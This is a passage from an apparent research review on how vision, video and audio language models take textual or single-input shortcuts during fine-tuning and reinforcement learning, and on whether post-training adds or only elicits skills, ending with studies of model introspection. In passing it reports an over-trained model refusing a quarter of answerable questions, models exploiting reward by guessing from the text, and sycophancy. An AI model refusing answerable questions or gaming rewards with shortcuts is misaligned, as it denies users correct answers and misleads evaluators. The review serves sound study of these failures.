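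The encoders must therefore have been supplying enough information to tell a suitable picture from an unsuitable one, though rejecting a black image takes very little information. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong pictures of the same kind as the right one, where a model has to check the details. People also found these hard to judge, with two annotators disagreeing on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 with black images. The training also made some models too cautious. In the worst run, the model refused to answer a quarter of the questions that came with the right picture.

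The improvement carried over to MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data. The share of unsuitable pictures that drew such an answer fell from 38% to 5%, and ordinary accuracy changed by less than a point. This suggests that the models check pictures generally, not just in familiar examples. But it doesn't show whether the language models could already make this check. They may have learned it from the new examples, and a good encoder would have made that much easier.

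Pretraining seems to explain much of the difference between these cases. The clearest failures to learn visual features come from networks, such as VSE++ and the joint sound-and-video network, that had to learn those features from scratch while something easier was available. Ge and colleagues' raw-pixel models had a similar problem with documents, although nobody has shown that a shortcut caused it. A model with a pretrained encoder starts with many of the features it needs, so a textual shortcut is more likely to affect whether the language model learns to use them. If so, a general-purpose model could read diagrams well and microscope slides badly, depending on how often its training included questions about each that only the picture could answer.

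## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to the use of images

After pretraining, developers usually train a vision-language model further on questions with known answers. This training could improve the model's ability to read pictures, leave that ability unchanged, or lead the model to guess from the text in some cases where it used to read the picture. Accuracy can rise in all three cases, so researchers have to distinguish them by testing the model without the picture, or with the wrong one, before and after the training.

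### Guessing improves along with watching

Shin and colleagues' video quiz shows how quickly guesses based on the text can improve. The clips come from Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos of people performing simple actions with objects. The task is to choose the description that fits each clip, and the wrong options usually describe a similar action with the same objects, such as moving a cup to the right instead of the left.

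As described earlier, fine-tuning raised text-only accuracy from 19.3% to 49.8%, even though the researchers had filtered out questions that their model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could already answer without the video. Text-only accuracy was far above chance after the first pass through the data, so stopping early would not have prevented the rise. It was also far above chance after training on only 1,000 of the roughly 57,000 questions. All seven models in the study, with up to 32 billion parameters, gained at least 20 points.

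The filter accounts for some of the 30.5-point rise. It had kept the questions the model tended to get wrong, so the model started below the 25.7% expected by chance, and almost any change in its guesses would have brought the score closer to chance. The final score was about 24 points above chance.

Shin and colleagues consider the regularities behind the shortcut hard to define, but their description of the quiz suggests one. Eight of the sixteen groups of actions have only two possible right answers, so the researchers added two fillers that are never correct. A model that learned to rule out these fillers and otherwise guessed would score about 36%. Something else must explain the rest of the rise, perhaps that some actions are more common than others. The order of the options does not explain it, since text-only accuracy was still 49.4% when they were shuffled on every pass.

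Shin and colleagues used Perception Test, which has different videos and freely written options, to see what happens when these regularities no longer hold. Fine-tuning left accuracy with the video unchanged at 61.1% but raised text-only accuracy from 21.3% to 38.3%. They conclude that the shortcut had displaced part of the model's use of the video.

The filter complicates this result even more than it does the first. The questions have three options, so a model that switched to random guessing would have scored 33.3%, a gain of 12 points. Only the remaining 5 points are evidence that the model had learned something useful from the text.

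The model's confidence is a better sign of harm. After fine-tuning, the model was much more confident in its text-only answers, although they were barely better than chance. The entropy of those answers fell from 0.90 nats to 0.37, where equal probability on every option would give 1.10.

Perception Test is also an unfavourable example. The model was tested on five other benchmarks that it had not trained on. When it was given the video, fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 1.8 to 11.8 points on four of them and lowered it by 1.5 points on the fifth, so some of what it learned about video carried over to new material.

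### Keeping fine-tuning away from the text

Shin and colleagues propose a remedy, VETO, that restricts which parts of a layer's input fine-tuning can respond to. It doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut.

A layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W. LoRA, a common low-cost way to fine-tune, leaves W alone and learns a correction made of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

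(W + BA)x.

VETO limits this correction in three steps:

1. Run the original model on 400 questions without their videos, and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Find the directions along which these inputs are largest, and keep just enough of them to cover 95% of the inputs' total squared size. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this takes about 250 directions out of 3,584.
3. After every training step, replace A with A(I − UUᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and the columns of U are the chosen directions.

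If an input lies entirely within the chosen directions, (I − UUᵀ)x is zero, so the correction has no effect and the layer responds exactly as it did before fine-tuning. When the model also receives the video, the inputs at the text tokens pick up information from it, and about 12% of their squared size falls outside the chosen directions, compared with 5% without the video. Fine-tuning can still use the part that falls outside.

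The table gives accuracy on the Something-Something quiz in percent.

| Training | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.1 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6 | 49.8 |
| VETO | 89.2 | 25.3 |
| Random directions instead of the text directions | 89.6 | 49.6 |
| Text directions removed once, after training | 82.4 | 21.6 |
| Loss that plays down questions a text-only model can answer | 83.4 | 32.6 |

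With VETO, text-only accuracy ended at chance, and accuracy with the video barely fell. The random directions are a useful control because they restrict the update just as much but do nothing against the shortcut. On Perception Test, the VETO model scored 64.3%, about three points above both the original and the ordinarily fine-tuned model. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning on the five other tests, by 1.5 to 3.4 points.

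VETO can't distinguish a shortcut from something useful the model learns about the text. It suits a task in which the model already understands the questions and only needs to get better at watching. It could be a worse fit for a task that also requires learning new terms, such as those of a medical specialty.

### Reinforcement learning with blank pictures

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers doesn't require the model to use the picture. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on about 2,100 geometry problems. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank picture, and in others with a diagram from a random problem. They tested the trained models on four sets of visual mathematics problems with the correct pictures. The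 table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Pictures during training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Correct | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random | 42.5 | 54.2 |

Training with blank pictures produced half of the normal gain in the smaller model and 86% of it in the larger one. Random pictures gave the larger model a score 0.7 points higher than correct ones did, but a difference that small doesn't mean much. Training on two other datasets produced a similar pattern.

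A model can learn from a problem with a missing diagram because it sometimes gets the answer right anyway. Before training, the larger model solved 9.7% of the geometry problems when the picture was blank. Training reinforces the reasoning in those attempts, some of which is useful in general. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mostly amplifies what the language model can already do. Part of the gain could also come from learning the expected answer format, which the reward checks too.

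The results suggest that the models still used pictures after training. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models with blank pictures to measure how many points the real ones added. For the smaller model, real pictures added 15.9 points before training, 18.6 after training with correct pictures, and 16.8 after training with blank ones. For the larger model, the figures were 21.7, 22.8 and 21.6. Training with correct pictures therefore slightly increased how much the models gained from pictures.

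MathVerse, one of the four test sets, presents its problems in several versions that differ in how much of the information is in the text. Normal training improved the larger model by 5.0 points on the version with the most information in the text, but by only 0.8 and 1.7 points on the two versions that rely most on the picture. The training helped mainly with reasoning about facts that the model could read in the question.

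### Credit for combining pictures

When a question involves several pictures, a model can also take a shortcut by answering from just one of them. Removing all the pictures wouldn't expose this shortcut, because the model does use one. *ASTERISM* checked 32,688 questions from 19 public benchmarks and found that 24.2% could be answered from one picture or from the question alone. It built its own benchmark from questions that need more than one picture.

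To check the selection, the researchers greyed out all the pictures but one and calculated

(accuracy with one picture − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy with all − accuracy with none).

Across 23 models, the median score was 0.78 on questions the researchers had removed because one picture or the text alone was enough to answer them, and 0.18 on the questions they kept. Models seem to rely on one picture even when it isn't enough. In three models the researchers examined closely, between 75% and 85% of the wrong answers matched an answer the same model gave when shown only one picture. Wrong options picked at random would have matched about half the time.

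Post-training has done little to change this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.7% on the new benchmark, and the best of 22 publicly available post-trained versions scored only 1.6 points higher. Most of the 22 were trained with reinforcement learning, but this comparison is weak evidence about its effects because only some of the versions were designed for questions with several pictures.

The researchers ran a fairer test by training the original model on 49,105 such questions. GRPO raised its score to 41.7%, and the best of four other existing methods reached 43.6%. Their method, *cross-image credit assignment* (CICA), reached 46.7% with the same data and reward for correct answers.

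GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. If the answer is correct, a phrase that compares two photographs gains no more than one that describes a single photograph. CICA estimates how much each token depends on having several pictures:

σ = ln p(token | all pictures) − ln p(token | best single picture).

The best single picture is the one that makes that token most probable, and it can differ from token to token. Suppose a model answers that one car is red and newer than the car in another picture. If "red" has a probability of 0.9 with all the pictures and with the first one alone, its σ is zero. If "newer" has a probability of 0.8 with all the pictures but 0.4 with the best single one, its σ is ln 2, or 0.69.

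CICA then multiplies the usual credit by a weight that is above 1 for tokens with a high σ and below 1 for those with a low σ. The weights average 1 over the tokens concerned, taking into account each answer's share of the update, so the method redistributes credit without adding any. In a wrong answer, tokens with a high σ get more of the blame. Applying the weights only to correct answers lowered the score to 44.1%, so weighting wrong answers also helps.

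The gain depends on giving extra credit to the right tokens. Shuffling the values of σ among the tokens gave a score of 41.3%, slightly below ordinary GRPO. Comparing each token's probability with its probability given no pictures, rather than given the best single picture, gave 44.4%. But that version's advantage over GRPO was only 0.8 points larger with all the pictures visible than with one, compared with 5.0 points for CICA. Rewarding dependence on pictures in general therefore made the model better at answering from one picture but did little for its ability to combine them.

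CICA also raised the scores of two stronger models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, by 2.6 and 4.9 points. Ordinary GRPO changed those scores by −0.9 and +1.0 points.

### Pictures that answer questions about sound

When a model is given video with sound, it can answer questions about the sound from the images. For example, when asked which instrument is playing, it may name the one on screen. In ordinary clips this answer is usually right, so it earns the same reward as an answer based on the sound.

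Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, measured how much this happens by swapping sounds between clips. They took two clips with the same question, such as whether there is a cello sound, where the answer is yes for one and no for the other. Combining each sound with each picture gives four versions. In each version, they measured the model's preference for "yes" as ln p(yes) − ln p(no). The audio effect is the average change in this preference when the sound changes and the picture stays the same, and the image effect is the reverse. Their *Shortcut Index* is

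|image effect| ÷ (|audio effect| + |image effect|),

which should be zero for a question about sound.

For Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes text, images and audio, the index was 0.48, so the picture influenced the answer almost as much as the sound did. HumanOmniV2, a version of this model trained further with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, had an index of 0.50. The difference is within the margin of error, so the shortcut was there before this post-training and remained afterwards.

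Ma and Lin also ran 1,000 steps of GRPO themselves, with rewards only for the right answer and the right format. The image effect grew about twice as much as the audio effect, but the index moved only 0.003 towards the picture, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to +0.016. The run is better evidence that GRPO left the imbalance in place than that GRPO worsened it.

A reward meant to encourage the use of both inputs made the imbalance between them slightly worse. In one run, a second model graded how well the first described what it saw and heard, and the index rose by 0.019 (the interval excludes zero). The two grades had equal weight, but the second model gave credit for visual descriptions about three times as often as for descriptions of sound.

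The remedy that worked was training on the swapped clips. *DMC-Repair* uses all four combinations of two pictures and two sounds and labels each one by the input the question is about. For a question about sound, each picture appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so the picture alone can't predict the answer. On questions set aside for a final test, the index fell from 0.559 to 0.224. When picture and sound disagreed, the model's written answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. An earlier version that used only the two original clips in each pair reduced the index by about a third as much, and the model followed the sound no more often than before.

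The repair also lasted through a further 8,274 steps of GRPO on other data. On the final test questions, the index did not change, and the model followed the sound another 9 points more often. On a separate set of questions, however, the average size of the image effect fell from 1.28 to 0.34 after the repair, then rose to 0.51 after the GRPO run.

Ordinary GRPO kept the index near 0.55 in one run and near 0.22 in the other. This makes sense if picture and sound nearly always agree in the training clips, because the reward is then the same whichever one the model uses. Reinforcement learning on such clips should therefore do little to create the right habit or to undo it.

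### Does an early penalty work better?

Ma and Lin applied their repair before the long GRPO run, so their results don't show whether it would have worked as well afterwards. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) compared early and late intervention directly, using Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and questions about videos.

Xu shuffled the frames of each video and measured how often the model gave the same answer as before, treating a high share as a sign that the model wasn't using the video. During ordinary reinforcement learning, this share stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, then climbed to about 0.91 within roughly a dozen steps. The share rose at the same time in a second run with a different random seed.

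Xu then added a penalty to the reward:

reward = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh.

Here a is 1 for a correct answer and f is 1 for the right format. The penalty term h is 1 when the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The share of unchanged answers settled at 0.91 with λ at 0, 0.67 with λ at 1, and 0.48 with λ at 2. Xu concludes that a stronger penalty suppresses the shortcut more.

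The reward itself gives a reason to doubt this. If the question is what colour a car is, a model that watches carefully will give the same correct answer whatever the order of the frames. When λ is 1, that answer earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. When λ is 2, the correct answer earns −1. The penalty therefore teaches the model to answer incorrectly whenever the order of the frames doesn't matter.

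Accuracy fell from 0.82 without the penalty to 0.61 and 0.55 with it. Xu argues that the shortcut had inflated the accuracy and that the penalty removed the excess. The averages in the paper can be used to calculate how the answers changed, as percentages of all the test questions.

| λ | Correct, changes with shuffling | Correct, stays the same | Wrong, stays the same | Wrong, changes with shuffling |
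|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 78 | 13 | 5 |
| 1 | 14 | 47 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 17 | 38 | 10 | 35 |

Correct answers that depend on the order of the frames rose from 4% to 17%, so the penalty may have taught the model something about order. But wrong answers that changed when the frames were shuffled rose the most, from 5% to 35%. A model that had only become more erratic would also produce such answers, and by Xu's measure it would seem to rely more on the video.

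The sudden rise around step 16 is ambiguous for the same reason. Even before it, shuffling the frames left the model's answer unchanged for about three quarters of the videos, perhaps because most of the questions don't depend on the order of events. The rise could mean that the model had begun to ignore the video, or that it had become better at finding the answer in individual frames, which shuffling leaves intact. Measuring text-only accuracy at the same steps would help separate these explanations.

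To test whether the timing of the penalty mattered, Xu took saved versions of the model from before, during and after the rise and trained each for another 50 steps with λ at 1. The version from before the rise ended with 60% of its answers unchanged, and the one from the middle with about 74% to 78%. The version from after the rise stayed between about 78% and 88%. But this last version started from a higher share, so part of the difference existed before the penalty began.

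Another of Xu's runs conflicts with the idea that the penalty has to come early. With λ set to 1 from the first step, the share of unchanged answers still rose to about 0.89, then fell to 0.67 within the 150-step run. So an early penalty didn't reliably prevent the rise, but the same penalty could reverse it with more training.

A penalty introduced late may take effect slowly at first, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts with identical rewards. After the rise, there should be more groups in which every attempt is correct, unaffected by shuffling and equally penalized. This would slow late correction but not prevent it.

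Xu describes the work as a case study of one model and one penalty, and its exact step numbers are unlikely to apply elsewhere. VETO provides separate evidence for acting early. Removing the text directions throughout training lowered accuracy with the video by 0.4 points, while removing them once at the end lowered it by 7.2. But the late version was not trained after the removal, and more training might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

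### Skills lost and skills never gained

Showing that a shortcut displaced a skill requires evidence that the model got worse at something it could do before, on questions where the shortcut doesn't help. The Perception Test result comes closest. In a further test, Shin and colleagues left the video in the input but blocked the connections that carry information from it to the text tokens. The table covers the questions each model got wrong with the video blocked, and gives the percentage it got right once the video was available again. These percentages are calculated from their figures.

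| Model | Something-Something quiz | Perception Test |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 43 | 58 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87 | 54 |
| VETO | 89 | 64 |

On the quiz, ordinary fine-tuning roughly doubled the model's success on questions it needed the video to answer, and VETO did only slightly better. The shortcut grew along with the video skill but did little to block it.

On Perception Test, the share fell from 58% to 54%. This is weak evidence of a small loss, because each model failed a different set of questions with the video blocked, and the sets may differ in difficulty. The gap between ordinary fine-tuning and VETO is larger, at ten points, and suggests that the model mostly missed an improvement it could have gained from the same data.

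Xu's experiment doesn't establish displacement. Accuracy was lower in the runs with the penalty than in the run without it, but the harmful reward could explain that. Showing a loss would require comparing each run with the model's accuracy on the same questions before training.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, pictures helped only slightly more after normal training than before, so the skill of using them barely improved. The failure to improve is clearer with several pictures, because a matched run allows a direct comparison. The same model, trained on the same questions, gained 1.0 point with GRPO and 6.0 with CICA, so neither the data nor the model's capacity prevented a larger gain. This resembles blocked acquisition, although CICA changed how the model received credit and left the shortcut in the data.

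The model that Ma and Lin studied already answered questions about sound partly from the picture before post-training. Most of the evidence in these five studies therefore concerns skills that post-training failed to add. The clearest case of fine-tuning displacing an existing skill is still CLIP, which became worse at matching pictures with captions after Bleeker and colleagues fine-tuned it on pictures with numbers drawn on them.

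## Whether post-training adds skills or selects among existing ones

Models post-trained on images, sound and video mostly failed to gain the skills researchers were looking for. Researchers who study language models disagree about whether post-training adds skills. Some think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to use methods it learned in pretraining. Others think it can also teach a model to do things it couldn't do before. If post-training only selects among existing skills, a shortcut can stop a model from using one of them, but it can't block a new skill, because none would have formed anyway.

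### What repeated attempts show

Both sides rely mostly on pass@k. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it solves the problem at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on another 20. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 60 of the problems and none on the other 40. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 4% to 54%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves about 77 of the 100 problems and the trained model only 60. Training made the model much more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

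Yue and colleagues (2025) reported such a crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says that their RLVR-trained models did better when k was small, but the base models did as well or better when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what its trained version can work out.

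In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing its most probable next token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then drew 64 random answers to each problem from the base model. It solved all 29 at least once, so it could sometimes solve these problems even before reinforcement learning.

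This was an easy test for the selection view, though, because the base model was already right on 23.5% of single random attempts at these problems. A problem that it solves once in a million attempts would be less likely to appear in such a set, because training would rarely have had a success to reinforce.

Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from learning the required answer format rather than from better reasoning. Du and colleagues also trained another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and counted an answer as fully correct only if it used the required format. A short training run raised the share of fully correct answers from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share in the right format from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format. But 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy on this second measure from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved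 the model's mathematics. The test with 64 attempts used a different model, so it doesn't show whether the base model could already have solved these additional problems if given many attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on a few word choices. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

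The base model wrote 96% of each answer, but this is weaker evidence for selection than it seems, because a few tokens can decide which method an answer follows, and the base model didn't favour the tokens that were changed. When the researchers kept the opening word but used the base model's preferred token at the later positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%. A sampling method that favours whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability gave no consistent gain on AIME. If reinforcement learning selects among existing methods here, it must select some that the base model seldom uses.

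### Lucky guesses at large k

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as solutions, so at large k it means little for multiple-choice questions. Guessing can also inflate scores on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In 256 independent random guesses, the right answer would come up at least once 23% of the time, and a model that can rule out most of the numbers would do better.

Guessing can also favour the base model. Its answers usually vary more, so its wrong methods produce more distinct numbers, one of which may be right by accident. A trained model that repeats the same wrong answer 256 times has no such chance. Part of a crossover at large k could come from varied guesses. But luck is a poor explanation for Du and colleagues' 29 problems, because a model rarely guesses an open-ended numerical answer correctly on nearly a quarter of its attempts.

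Failing 64 attempts doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill either. The best test of whether training adds a skill therefore uses tasks that a model can't solve by guessing, and a base model that fails them in a great many attempts.

### From partial credit to complete programs

Sun and colleagues built such a test, called DELTA. It includes puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model had seen in pretraining. A program can take a colour off the front of a tape, add a colour to the end, and send the robot to different places depending on the front colour. A solution has to pass every test case, so a lucky guess is very unlikely to succeed.

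In the main experiment, a program had to accept a robot only if its tape contained a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Before training, it solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding it:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Only for complete solutions | No progress |
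| For the share of test cases passed | Progress stops after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions |
| First for the share of test cases, then only for complete solutions | About 450 nearly flat steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

If only complete solutions earn reward and the model produces none, all the programs in each GRPO group get the same reward, so there is no update. Partial credit for passing test cases solves this problem, because some failed programs pass more of them than others.

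Training on partial credit alone does stall, and this result bears most directly on blocking. Sun and colleagues don't describe the programs the model wrote at this stage, but a simple strategy could earn most of the reward. A program that looks only for green, green, red, the start of the sequence, would fail only on tapes that contain that start but not the rest. An attempt at the complete solution with one mistake might pass fewer test cases, and training would then discourage it, as in the earlier example of a hard strategy that is worse at first.

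After the switch, an almost correct program gets no reward, so a failed attempt at the complete solution no longer scores worse than the shortcut. This could explain why the same model then made progress. But the experiment doesn't exactly fit the definition of blocked acquisition. Rewarding only complete solutions from the start also failed, so the model needed partial credit at first and then its removal. A firmer conclusion would require a run that gave partial credit throughout and lasted as long as the two stages combined.

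It's also unclear how often the model was producing complete solutions when the reward changed. The paper gives the rate as below 0.01% in one place and below 1% in another. Each training step used 768 attempts, so a rate of 0.01% would mean about one success every 13 steps, while 1% would mean about eight per step.

The sudden rise could come from steady reinforcement of a strategy the model already used occasionally, rather than from a discovery at that moment. Suppose that one strategy always succeeds, all others always fail, and successes are still rare. A group of 16 attempts then hardly ever contains more than one success, so the push towards the good strategy is proportional to its share of attempts. The effect of a given push on that share is also proportional to the share, so the share grows at a rate roughly proportional to its square. Going from 0.1% to 1% would therefore take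 about ten times as many steps as going from 1% to 10%, and the success rate would stay nearly flat for a long time before jumping.

The base model's 128 failures per puzzle also don't prove that it had no chance of success. If it succeeded once in 5,000 attempts on average, it would still have about an 8% chance of failing all 12,800 attempts at the 100 test puzzles. The experiment shows more clearly that ordinary training on complete solutions couldn't make use of any such chance, and that a different sequence of rewards could.

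Practice on easier puzzles worked as a substitute for partial credit, but only if the puzzles were related. After training on puzzles about recognizing patterns in the tape, the model went on to solve nearly all of the sequence puzzles. Puzzles that treated the tape as a number were about as difficult, but after training on them the model made little progress on the sequence puzzles. These results fit the idea that a model learns a hard skill more easily if it can reuse parts of an easier one.

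With this method, the share of test cases passed on a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never found a complete solution. But Sun and colleagues saw the same flat stretch and sudden rise in a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, and in a task where a model writes programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate parts of the ball task, such as moving walls and gravity, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined them, up from almost none. It still scored near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

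### Long training and agents that search

*ProRL*, a 2025 study of unusually long reinforcement learning, also provides evidence that post-training adds skills. According to Sun and colleagues, the training improved performance on puzzles with shapes made of letters, on which the base model had done poorly. They add that such studies train on large mixtures of problems, which makes it hard to tell how a new strategy arose.

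Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, suggest that the answer depends on whether a model can look things up. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model has to search for the director's name and then for that person. More attempts don't help if each attempt allows only one search. They therefore measure pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of searching.

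The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions and tested it on 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts and five rounds, the base model solved 77 questions and the trained model solved 81. On single attempts, the base model scored slightly higher, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The trained model therefore improved relative to the base model with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

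The difference is small. The trained model solved five questions that the base model didn't, and the base model solved one that the trained model didn't. If chance alone decided which model solved each of these six questions, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. On a mathematics test where the researchers expected no effect, each model solved three problems that the other didn't. The base model may also be able to solve a question that it missed 64 times.

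The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 of the test questions. This copy and the model trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) differed on ten questions, of which the GRPO model solved nine. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. In 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned copy tried about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the GRPO model. Imitating experts apparently made the model vary its searches much less and rely on a few standard ones.

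Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent new capabilities by making the model use some of its existing strategies more often. They found little sign of new strategies, however, so their evidence is compatible with selection among existing skills.

*KARL* (2026), a Databricks report on agents that search company documents and other collections, also argues that reinforcement learning does more than select among existing skills. Training on two kinds of search task improved performance on four other kinds. The agent may have learned a new, general way of searching. The improvement could also have occurred if the base model already had a good search method and training made it use that method more often.

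### When the two positions conflict

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines terms that make the dispute easier to state. A model's *accessible support* is the set of behaviours it can produce with limited attempts and computing. *Elicitation* makes behaviours in this set more likely, while *creation* adds new ones to it. Either can come from supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, because examples from a stronger source can teach a model something it would never have produced.

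Many methods of reinforcement learning include a penalty for moving away from the base model. Li and Liu use a standard result for the best possible compromise between reward and penalty. If the base model gives an answer y with probability p₀(y), and the answer earns reward R(y), the trained model should give it with probability

q(y) = p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and β is 0.1. A model that was right once in 10,000 attempts would then be right 69% of the time. One that was right once in a million attempts would reach only 2%, and one that was never right would stay at zero. Elicitation can thus produce a very large gain, and a large gain is no proof of creation.

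The formula describes the ideal result of training but not how training reaches it. Training can't reward a correct answer that the model never samples, even if the formula allows that answer. Sun and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiments, so only the difficulty of finding a complete solution kept their model from reaching one.

Li and Liu divide the cases further. A behaviour may be common in the base model, or rare but reachable by repeated sampling. It may also lie behind a *barrier*, meaning that it requires several unlikely steps and ordinary sampling seldom completes them all. Crossing a barrier requires changing how the model produces or preserves its attempts, such as by adding a search procedure or rewarding useful steps. Finally, the model may be unable to produce the behaviour at all.

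The 29 problems from Du and colleagues are cases where correct solutions were rare but reachable. The sequence puzzles in DELTA look more like a barrier that partial credit helped the model cross. These findings are compatible because they concern different tasks and starting points. The two positions conflict only if someone states them as universal rules. DELTA is good evidence, at a budget of 128 attempts, against the claim that reinforcement learning can never do more than elicit existing skills. The problems from Du and colleagues show that a rise in accuracy doesn't always mean it has done more.

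However, the boundary between creating and eliciting a skill depends on how many attempts a researcher samples. If a skill shows up once in 5,000 attempts, a researcher who samples 128 times would count it as created, while one who samples 100,000 times would count it as elicited. Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no single correct measure, and their paper reports no experiments. For judging whether a shortcut blocks a harder skill, the useful budget is the number of attempts in the training run. If a run is unlikely to sample a success before the model settles on an easier strategy, it makes little difference whether the skill was absent or extremely rare.

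### Self-report as a hard case

A program can check answers to tasks in mathematics and programming, but checking what a model says about itself is much harder. People have written a great deal about their own thoughts and feelings, and a language model learns to continue such text. It can therefore describe a mind convincingly without any access to its own internal states.

Imitating human self-descriptions resembles a shortcut with a loss gap of zero. People wrote that text about their own minds, so a model that could accurately report its own internal states would predict their words no better than a good imitator. Post-training can have the same weakness. If every example teaches the model to say that it is an AI without feelings, it can fit them all with one fixed reply. On this sceptical argument, nothing in training favours real introspection, and a fluent self-description is no evidence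 of it.

The argument shows that models have little direct reason to learn introspection, but they could still acquire some of it as a by-product of other skills. To find out whether they have, researchers need tests on which imitation gives the wrong answer.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately, even though the second had learned from examples of what the first actually does. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that its behaviour doesn't reveal to others. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

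Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to explain which features of an input had influenced their answers. To get correct explanations for training, the researchers changed the inputs to an earlier version of the model, or to a different model that behaved similarly, and recorded how the answers changed. They never updated these explanations. Even so, the trained model's explanations often matched its own current behaviour better than they matched the source model's. A model that merely imitated its training data should have kept describing the source model.

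The model learned to report on itself although the training examples described something else. Perhaps using its own existing tendencies was easier than learning another model's. The effect depended on the training explanations being close enough to the model's own behaviour. Guo and colleagues report that it also held for refusals and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and that it occurred despite some errors in the training explanations.

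A model may be able to predict its own answers without examining anything about itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions whose answers had a random word as their first or second word. Afterwards the model, choosing from the 50 words used in training, could often say what its first word would be, although it hadn't been trained to make such predictions. The paper treats this as introspection that arises without special training. But a model that has linked a question with a word may produce that word whenever the question appears, including when someone asks for a prediction.

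### Detecting an injected thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions for introspection. A model's report of its own state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier words. It must also somehow represent that it is in that state, so a mere tendency to say a certain word does not count.

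Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models could notice changes to their internal activity. For example, he recorded a model's activity on text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a comparison text, and added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected idea about 20% of the time.

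This is good evidence that the reports depended on the internal state, because Lindsey controlled that state. But the models usually failed, and other details in their answers may have been invented. Lindsey also notes that he didn't directly demonstrate the last of the four conditions. The experiments don't show whether the models have experiences.

Pass@k would be useless for testing whether a model can detect injected thoughts, because the model can easily guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Measuring this ability requires comparing how often the model reports an injected thought when there is one with how often it reports one when there isn't.

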